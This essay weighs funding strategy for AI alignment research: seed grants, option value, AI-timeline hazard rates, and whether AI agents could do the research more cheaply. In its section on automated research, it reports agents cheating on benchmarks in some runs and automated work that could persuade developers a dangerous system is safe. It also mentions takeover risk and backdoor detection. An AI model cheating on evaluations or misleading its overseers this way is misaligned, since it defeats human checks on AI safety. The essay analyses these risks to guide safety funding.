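A funder that can't choose between forecasts should average the seed grant's results under each one, not the hazard rates. Suppose it gives even odds to a slow world with a 5% hazard and a fast one with 60%. The average hazard is 32.5%, at which the grant loses everything, but averaging its results in the two worlds gives a gain of $0.06 million. Most of the value comes from the slow world. A year without advanced AI would also raise the funder's confidence that it is in the slow world from 50% to 63%, just when it has to decide about the $5 million. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails whenever events take longer.

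### When should a funder skip the gate?

If a programme is already worth funding, a deadline can make it better to skip the seed grant and commit at once. Suppose success would be worth $300 million instead of $30 million, and the test is more accurate, giving a good signal for 90% of promising directions and 10% of the others. Without a deadline, committing immediately is worth $25 million and seeding first is worth $25.9 million. With the test, the funder misses a tenth of the promising directions, but loses less from this than it saves by avoiding failed programmes.

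At a 10% hazard rate, committing now becomes the better plan, worth $19.6 million compared with $19.0 million for seeding first. The gate still saves about $4 million in expected spending, net of the seed grant, but the extra year and the missed successes reduce the expected payoff by about $4.6 million. The two plans are worth the same at a hazard rate of just over 5%, which corresponds to even odds of arrival within 13 years. For a direction with a payoff this large, even fairly long timelines can justify skipping a year-long gate.

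Short AI timelines make it easier to justify skipping a slow test than a fast one. At a 10% hazard, an equally accurate test is still worth running first if it takes less than about eight and a half months. At a 30% hazard, the limit is about seven months.

The funder may also be able to start the programme while running the test. If only $1 million of the $5 million is due in the first year, and the funder cancels the rest after a bad signal, this plan is worth $20.3 million at a 10% hazard. The same payment schedule without the test is worth $19.9 million. Because the test no longer delays the programme, it only has to recover its own cost.

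Short timelines worsen a project that already has a negative expected value. With the original $30 million payoff, a 10% hazard raises the loss on an immediate commitment from $2 million to $2.5 million.

### How fast should a funder spend its whole budget?

Two older models address how quickly donors should spend their total funds given the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Donors earn interest on money they keep, but if they spend it after AGI arrives, it may be too late to make AGI safe.

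Dickens's toy model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, treats all donors as a single donor who decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. It assumes that money can be turned into research instantly and at any scale. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are both uncertain, and each follows a long-tailed distribution. Everyone dies if the research is insufficient; otherwise, the donor also benefits from whatever money is left.

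With even odds of AGI by about 2050, the optimal spending rate in the model is at most 3% of capital a year. With even odds within ten years, the optimal rate is 5% for the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI still hasn't arrived. In an earlier version that assigned no value to leftover money, optimal spending was much faster, and sometimes the donor spent everything at once. The low rates therefore depend heavily on the donor having a good use for leftover money.

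*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who divides spending between research and influence over AI developers. Each extra dollar spent in a year buys less than the one before. As progress accumulates, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder tries to maximise the overall chance of success across the possible dates of AGI's arrival.

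They found that the best spending rate was usually between 5% and 35% of capital a year, while actual spending was at most 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate over the 2020s averaged about 30% a year if there were even odds of AGI by 2030, 12% if the date was 2040, and 10% if it was 2050. The 35% figure came from combining the 2030 date with a hard problem. In most cases, the best schedule was 5% to 15% better than spending only each year's investment growth.

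In the model, the funder may also receive a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, and spend some of its remaining money in a final burst. Spending 20% over one year raised the model's measure of success by 56% compared with no alarm. This also increased earlier spending, though one might expect it to favour saving.

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) then calculated the value of a better forecast. A funder almost certain that AGI was most likely around 2039 would gain 40% by switching to the schedule for 2027, if the 2027 forecast was right. A funder making the opposite correction would gain 20%. Changing confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points made little difference.

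These models are now mainly of historical interest. Cook and Corlouer's shortest scenario gave even odds of AGI by 2030, and Dickens's gave ten years. The AI Futures Project's current forecast is shorter than either. The direction of the result has held up better than the percentages, since spending is faster in both models when AGI is nearer. But neither model includes a project that takes two years to finish, and Dickens's assumption of instant research leaves out the research time that removes the value of the seed grant above.

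*We need unhobbled donors* makes the practical case for early spending. New staff take time to become useful, organisations take years to earn the trust of policymakers, and more capital may not help much by 2028 or 2029. Giving too early is therefore a much smaller mistake than giving too late. This argument is persuasive for training people and founding organisations, but much less so for work that AI will soon do for almost nothing.

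### Could AI do the research later, for less?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the best evidence so far that AI can do some alignment research. In the study, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, ran them for about 30 minutes on a single chip and compared scores.

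The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

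The comparison is biased towards the agents because the researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Even so, the cost difference is so large that a funder should hesitate to pay people for this kind of search.

A funder should hesitate less over other kinds of work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied the creation of new benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that research agents were not good enough at locating hacks, where a system has gained its score by cheating. These findings fit fairly well with Chen and colleagues' study, in which people had to choose the tests but the agents did not need human ideas after that.

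AI labour can be a reason to wait or to start now. Suppose AI will halve the cost and length of any programme that begins a year from now, so the follow-on programme in the earlier example would cost $2.5 million and take one year. A seed grant made today would then be worth $1.18 million at a 10% hazard and $0.64 million at 30%, where it previously lost money. AI progress brings the deadline closer, but it could also shorten the programme enough to finish in time.

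But next year AI might also be able to run the seed study itself in a month for $50,000. The table compares the choices.

| | 10% hazard rate | 30% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make the seed grant now | $1.18m | $0.64m |
| Wait a year, and AI can run the seed study | $1.32m | $0.78m |
| Wait a year, and AI can't run it | $1.06m | $0.47m |
| Chance that AI can run it at which waiting breaks even | 44% | 54% |

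Waiting is better if the chance that AI will be able to do the test is above 54%, because starting a study that now takes a year would gain only a month. A funder should therefore estimate that chance for each study. It is surely above 54% for a search through training methods with good benchmarks, but it may be far lower for a new definition of what it means for an AI system to have a goal.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a different argument against hurrying in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The paper defines leverage as the good an action would do if a given timeline turned out to be true, and compares timelines in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the date is 2027, fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI taking over is higher, so each contribution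 might count for more. But a later date leaves more time to build up money, staff and understanding.

Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would then do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage when AI is two to ten years away. Researchers who can start immediately should lean towards the short end of that range and funders towards the long end, partly because large sums are hard to spend well quickly and AI workers may later provide a good use for them.

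This is a rough research note from January 2026, and its estimates of the value of the future are highly speculative. It also deliberately leaves aside how likely each date is. If a funder thinks 2027 has a 60% chance and 2035 has 40%, a grant aimed at 2035 needs 1.5 times the leverage of one aimed at 2027 to be equally good. The autumn's forecasts therefore weaken the practical conclusion without refuting the argument. Forethought's point that money is hard to spend quickly is still a good reason to keep some in reserve for AI labour.

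*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes combining that reserve with gates. The first grant might be $5 million for a year. If a team shows that spending more on its automated research improves safety further, the funder follows with $14 million and then $108 million, perhaps only a few months later. The funder and the team agree in advance on the evidence needed for the next payment.

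Such short stages suit automated work, since agents can produce a result in days and a funder can add more of them without recruiting anyone. The weak point is the measure of safety, because a team with $100 million of computing time can try a huge number of ways to raise the score without improving safety. The proposal accepts this risk and says that a programme should probably stop if every measure fails in this way. It predicts that conceptual research will be the most difficult, because current models tend to give some answer instead of a good one.

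### Which work has to come before that help?

Research that people need in order to use AI researchers safely most clearly can't wait. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement on them is often wrong. When an AI is trained to satisfy human reviewers on such tasks, the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

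The results are also hard to combine, because ten AI-written papers may each suggest that a new model is safe, yet all depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. In the original seed-grant example, two independent good signals would multiply the odds that a direction is promising by 16. If the second repeats the first one's mistakes, the odds are multiplied by only 4. Copies of one model share training and weights, so their errors are likely to be more alike than those of separate human teams.

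Bowkis and colleagues suggest several projects that could start now. One would give agents records from a finished research project, dated after their training cutoff, and test whether they reach the right result. Another would have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team try to find them with AI help. A third would test whether agents can combine pieces of evidence that aren't independent. A funder could start any of these for a modest sum, and the results would affect how much it should trust all later automated research.

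Better benchmarks also turn problems that AI can't be trusted with into ones it can work on cheaply. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although researchers can measure many specific failures. Chen and colleagues found that agents which improved their score on only one benchmark did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere, so a fault needs several good tests before agents can work on it usefully.

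Theoretical work may also be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an incomplete research agenda can direct the research of later AI systems, and that without it people would have to rely more on those systems' own judgement. It names agent foundations as the sort of work that would benefit most.

In the model above, a programme interrupted by advanced AI therefore keeps some of its value. At a 30% hazard, the one-year seed grant and two-year programme break even if an unfinished programme is worth about 23% as much as a finished one. One commenter guesses that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. If an unfinished programme keeps only 10% of its value, the seed grant still loses $0.11 million. Commenters also object that AI developers may never assign their agents to an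 unpopular theory, and that a flawed agenda could lead those agents in the wrong direction. These objections are serious, but a theorist can partly answer them by writing down the open problems and how to recognise a solution, in a form an outsider could use.

Some data take years to collect whatever tools are available, and a person can't gain five years' experience in one. Better tools can speed up engineering, however, and another commenter recommends delaying projects that mainly need large amounts of code until AI makes the code cheap. If a proposal contains both kinds of work, the funder can pay for the data, the tests and the problem statement now, and leave the software until the next gate.

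## Does option value justify seeding speculative alignment directions?

Option value can justify a seed grant for a direction that will probably fail. The argument needs six premises:

1. The seed grant is cheap relative to the follow-on programme.
2. Success would be very valuable.
3. The signal can change the funder's decision.
4. Money and people will be available to expand the work.
5. The funder will stop after a bad signal.
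6. Seeding does no lasting harm.

Moderate doubts about several premises add up quickly. The $0.2 million seed grant in the earlier example was worth $0.9 million. Suppose there is only an even chance that anyone can carry out the $5 million programme, and the funder wrongly continues 10% of projects with bad signals. The grant is then worth about $0.2 million. (This example and the other worked examples below are invented.)

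### Value, signal and stopping

The seed-grant example breaks even if success is worth only about $19 million. But if the chance of success were 1% instead of 10%, success would have to be worth $154 million. The case for funding more speculative directions therefore depends more heavily on the assumed value of success, which nobody can check.

The result of a seed grant can change the decision about further funding if the grant includes a test that bad ideas rarely pass. Some theoretical work has no such test, and option value then gives no reason to fund it. Stopping is easier after a seed grant than during a large programme because the grant ends by itself. Still, someone other than the officer who chose the grant should judge the result.

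### What does it cost to choose a small grant?

A seed grant costs more than the researchers receive, because somebody has to read the applications. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. That is about $120,000 per working day, and without the new hire the money would usually go ungranted for another year.

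Suppose a year's delay makes money 10% less useful, so a day of review costs $12,000. If the grantmaker spends a day on each of ten applications and funds one, the review costs $120,000. This lowers the value of the seed grant in the example from $0.9 million to $0.78 million, which is tolerable. The same review would raise the total cost of a $25,000 grant almost sixfold.

Large funders therefore have good reason to leave small grants to other funders, but some of those are closing. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017, averaging about $43,000, before its managers decided to close it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that many of the fund's most exciting grants took disproportionate time and created legal risks. It also argues that spending billions well depends less on evaluators' hours than on noticing underrated ideas. Longview Philanthropy is closing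 a similar fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

EA Funds, which distributes pooled donations, has started a replacement with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. Another new scheme, Lightcone Commons, lets several funders use the same evaluators. Its normal evaluator fee is 2%, or $500 on a $25,000 grant, so larger grants in effect help pay for reviewing small ones.

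### Who will pay for the next stage, and who will do the work?

If nobody can expand a project, the seed grant is worth only its own results. But a modest chance of expansion can justify the grant. In the example, the signal is worth $1.1 million before subtracting the cost of the grant, so the grant breaks even if there is an 18% chance that both money and a team will be available to expand the project.

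Money for large alignment projects has become much easier to find. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and security in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It sometimes makes a very large first grant when it is confident enough, so seed grants matter most for directions it is not yet confident in. Its main constraint is staff time. One of its grantmakers explained in the discussion of the recruitment post that a successful group may still lack money because nobody has had time to review it.

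Future funding for AI safety depends heavily on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since done so. Many safety funders hold wealth tied to AI, so Chen also asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80% of their value.

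A programme's funding and the time it has to finish are linked. If AI companies prosper, funders will have more money, but advanced AI may arrive before the programme finishes. If the companies collapse, there may be more time and less money. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely. In a boom, there is a 90% chance of having the money and a 40% chance of finishing in time. In a slump, the chances are 30% and 90%. The overall chance of having both is 31.5%, whereas multiplying the average chances, 60% and 65%, would give 39%.

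People may be scarcer than money. In June 2026, researchers from AISI and the research group Timaeus launched Resolution, a non-profit that hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders acknowledge a shortage of experienced researchers to lead new organisations, and say their own hiring may make it worse. A funder should include in a programme's cost the value of the work its staff would otherwise have done. If that work is worth $2 million, the programme in the example effectively costs $7 million, and the seed grant is worth $0.38 million instead of $0.9 million.

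EA Funds replies that the number of founders isn't fixed. Many people won't leave a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising, and a reliable first grant makes it easier to try. Seed grants could therefore help create organisations that later grants can fund. This is plausible, but organisations take time to build, so seed grants made this year won't provide staff in time for a programme that has to start next month.

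### Who owns the option?

A drug company can patent what it learns, but alignment researchers usually publish, so any funder can act on their results. Business researchers call this a shared option. Li and colleagues report that Kester (1984) suggested firms tend to use shared options early, before competitors can reduce their value. A charitable funder has less reason to hurry, because it gains if someone else pays for the programme.

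Sharing makes a seed grant more valuable to society. If five funders each have an independent 20% chance of being able to pay for the next stage, there is a 67% chance that at least one can.

It also weakens each funder's reason to pay for the first test. Suppose six funders benefit equally from the seed grant in the example. The signal is worth about $0.18 million to each, so none of them would spend $0.2 million on it alone, even though together they would gain $0.9 million after paying for the grant.

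A charity that counts benefits to everyone has to account for the chance that another funder would make the same grant anyway. If that chance is 70%, and both funders' money would do equal good elsewhere, making the grant adds only $0.27 million.

Pooling money helps with both problems. The Alignment Project does this, and its backers include competitors such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to UK AISI. When several funders want the same project, Lightcone Commons also splits the cost among them in proportion to how much each is giving away. A funder then has less to gain by waiting for someone else to pay, though it could still save money by understating its interest.

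### Why can't a funder add up its options?

A funder with ten seed grants may have much less than ten times the option value of one. Vassolo, Anand and Folta (2004) studied this problem in alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, in *Non-additivity in portfolios of exploration activities*. If two alliances are pursuing the same discovery, success in one makes the other less valuable, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. If both can use knowledge the company already has, each costs less, and together they may be worth more than that sum.

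An earlier version, *Understanding Exploration of New Capabilities Using Real Options and Diversification Lenses*, covers 363 alliances that began between 1989 and 1999. The pharmaceutical companies sold their stakes in 62 and bought out their partners in 14. They were more likely to leave an alliance if its technology overlapped with their other alliances, and more likely to buy a partner if its technology was close to their own. Both findings fit the theory, but neither measures what the options were worth, and the second is based on only 14 buyouts.

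The next table applies the idea to two seed grants like the one in the example.

| The two directions | Value of both grants | Added by the second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Different results, independent chances | $1.80m | $0.90m |
| Same result, independent chances | $1.61m | $0.71m |
| Same result, same underlying idea | $1.02m | $0.12m |
| Different results, $0.1m saved by sharing equipment | $1.90m | $1.00m |

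The funder loses little here if two directions aim at the same result, because they rarely both succeed. It loses far more if they rely on the same idea, because the second grant then provides just another signal about the first direction, and the funder pays for the programme only if both signals are good. A funder should therefore prefer directions that could succeed for different reasons over several versions of a fashionable one.

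Some research directions may be worth more together than separately. Resolution expects learning theory to show when during training developers can best influence a model, and methods such as debate to show what behaviour to aim for. Neither might be enough alone. The founders base this view partly on their own collaboration. Because the view also supports their case for one large organisation, a funder should ask for examples in which such a combination has worked.

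### Can a seed grant do lasting harm?

Unlike the buyer of a share option, a research funder can lose more than it has paid, because refusing to make the next payment doesn't withdraw what the researchers have already published.

The main worry is that safety research may also make AI more capable or easier to sell. Learning from human preferences is the obvious example, since a chatbot that follows instructions is a better product. Companies might then deploy AI sooner, while more serious dangers remain. In the seed-grant example, a 3% chance of a harm as large as the benefit of success would cancel the whole $0.9 million. Anyone who values success at billions of dollars because it might prevent a catastrophe should also consider harms on that scale.

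Supporters can reply that one small grant adds little to what AI companies already spend on making models more capable, and that researchers can withhold a dangerous result. This is a stronger argument for a pilot study than for a large programme. But withholding a result loses some of the benefit of sharing it, because other funders can't act on it. Resolution intends to publish quickly and openly by default, after checking whether the research could also do harm.

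People also disagree about whether research programmes are easy to stop. Some argue that a funder unsure about safety research should keep it going, because stopping a programme later is easier than restarting one. Critics answer that a programme can be very hard to stop once people earn their living from it, especially if outsiders can't judge the work.

Which side is right probably depends on the size of the programme. Two researchers on a one-year grant have little power to keep a direction alive, and the direction may end if they leave. An organisation with 60 staff has salaries to pay and supporters who want it to survive. The follow-on programme is therefore usually harder to undo than the seed grant. If winding down each failed programme in the example costs an extra $1 million, the seed grant's value falls from $0.9 million to $0.72 million.

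### What survives when a direction fails?

A failed direction can leave behind trained researchers, useful tools and negative results. *Regranting in 2026* describes two small grants for interpretability. One went to a researcher who released SAE Lens, a software library for work on sparse autoencoders, and now leads model transparency work at AISI. The other supported Neuronpedia, which began as an idea for a game and became a public tool that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Neither benefit depended on sparse autoencoders fully explaining how models think. But both examples are successes from an article that favours such grants, and a typical small grant may leave much less behind.

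A funder can easily count these benefits twice. The money the funder saves by avoiding a bad programme is already part of the option value, so the funder can add only what a negative result saves other people. If the researcher would join the follow-on programme, the estimate of that programme's value should already include the skills the researcher gains from training. If the training is worth $0.1 million when the programme doesn't go ahead, which happens 74% of the time, the funder should add $0.074 million.

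Ordinary grants train people too, so if the money would otherwise have gone to a safer project that trained an equally good researcher, the training is no reason to prefer the speculative one. If a seed grant is worthwhile only because of the tools and training it produces, the funder can still make it, but option value doesn't justify it.

### Singular learning theory, premise by premise

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how systems such as neural networks learn. In 2023 the founders of Timaeus proposed using it to study how structure forms inside a network during training. They hoped to build tests that would help developers prevent dangerous abilities and values from forming. Their seed grant does well on cost and expansion but less well on signal. The grant is also easy to trace only because the group survived and grew, which makes it a favourable example.

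Timaeus began with a $142,000 grant from Manifund, a platform where selected advisers direct donors' money. The grant was small compared with Timaeus's 2025 funding of about $2.5 million.

A theory that explained how training data shape a model could be very valuable, because it might help developers predict the model's behaviour in situations they can't test. But Resolution, which Timaeus has joined, doesn't expect the theory to solve alignment alone, so much of the theory's value depends on progress in other directions.

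The signal was only partly informative. In its Manifund proposal, the team planned to spend six months studying whether abrupt changes called phase transitions organise a network's training. It expected to "confirm" that the approach was viable and named no result that would count as failure. The team then found that larger models don't have the same sharp transitions as small ones, but do develop in stages that the theory can help detect. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* describes this as a success. That may be fair, but a sceptical funder could have treated the lack of similar transitions as a reason to stop.

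By early 2025, Timaeus had applied its main measurement to models with billions of parameters, but it acknowledged that its basic science did not yet show any benefit for safety. The early work was therefore better evidence that the mathematics applied to neural networks than that it would help align them. Adam Gleave, an informal adviser to the group, praised how well the team worked but had not evaluated its research in depth. He was wary of such theories because other elegant-looking ones had explained little.

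The group did expand, but mostly with money from other funders. In 2024 it asked for $670,000 on Manifund and received $80,680, or 12%. AISI, Coefficient Giving and another funder supplied much of the rest. Coefficient Giving later awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Those conditions test whether the organisation can grow, not whether singular learning theory works.

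Sharing had mixed effects. Someone else succeeded with a project similar to the group's planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger. Other researchers also developed some of the ideas behind the group's work on evaluating models. This made the group's projects less valuable, but the field still got the results.

The group has shown it can drop projects. Of the four in its 2024 proposal, it left one unstarted, did not build the detector planned in another, and turned the other two into different work. It has not had to decide whether to abandon the theory itself, and that decision would be much harder now that a large organisation includes the theory among its main directions.

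The premise about lasting harm is the hardest for an outsider to check. In the 2023 proposal, the team rated the risk of speeding up AI capabilities as quite low for the first year but was less confident about later years. It planned a confidential assessment and decided project by project what to publish. Methods for shaping a model through its training data could help anyone who trains one, whatever their aims. A funder considering the larger programme could have asked an independent reviewer to read the assessment before committing the money.
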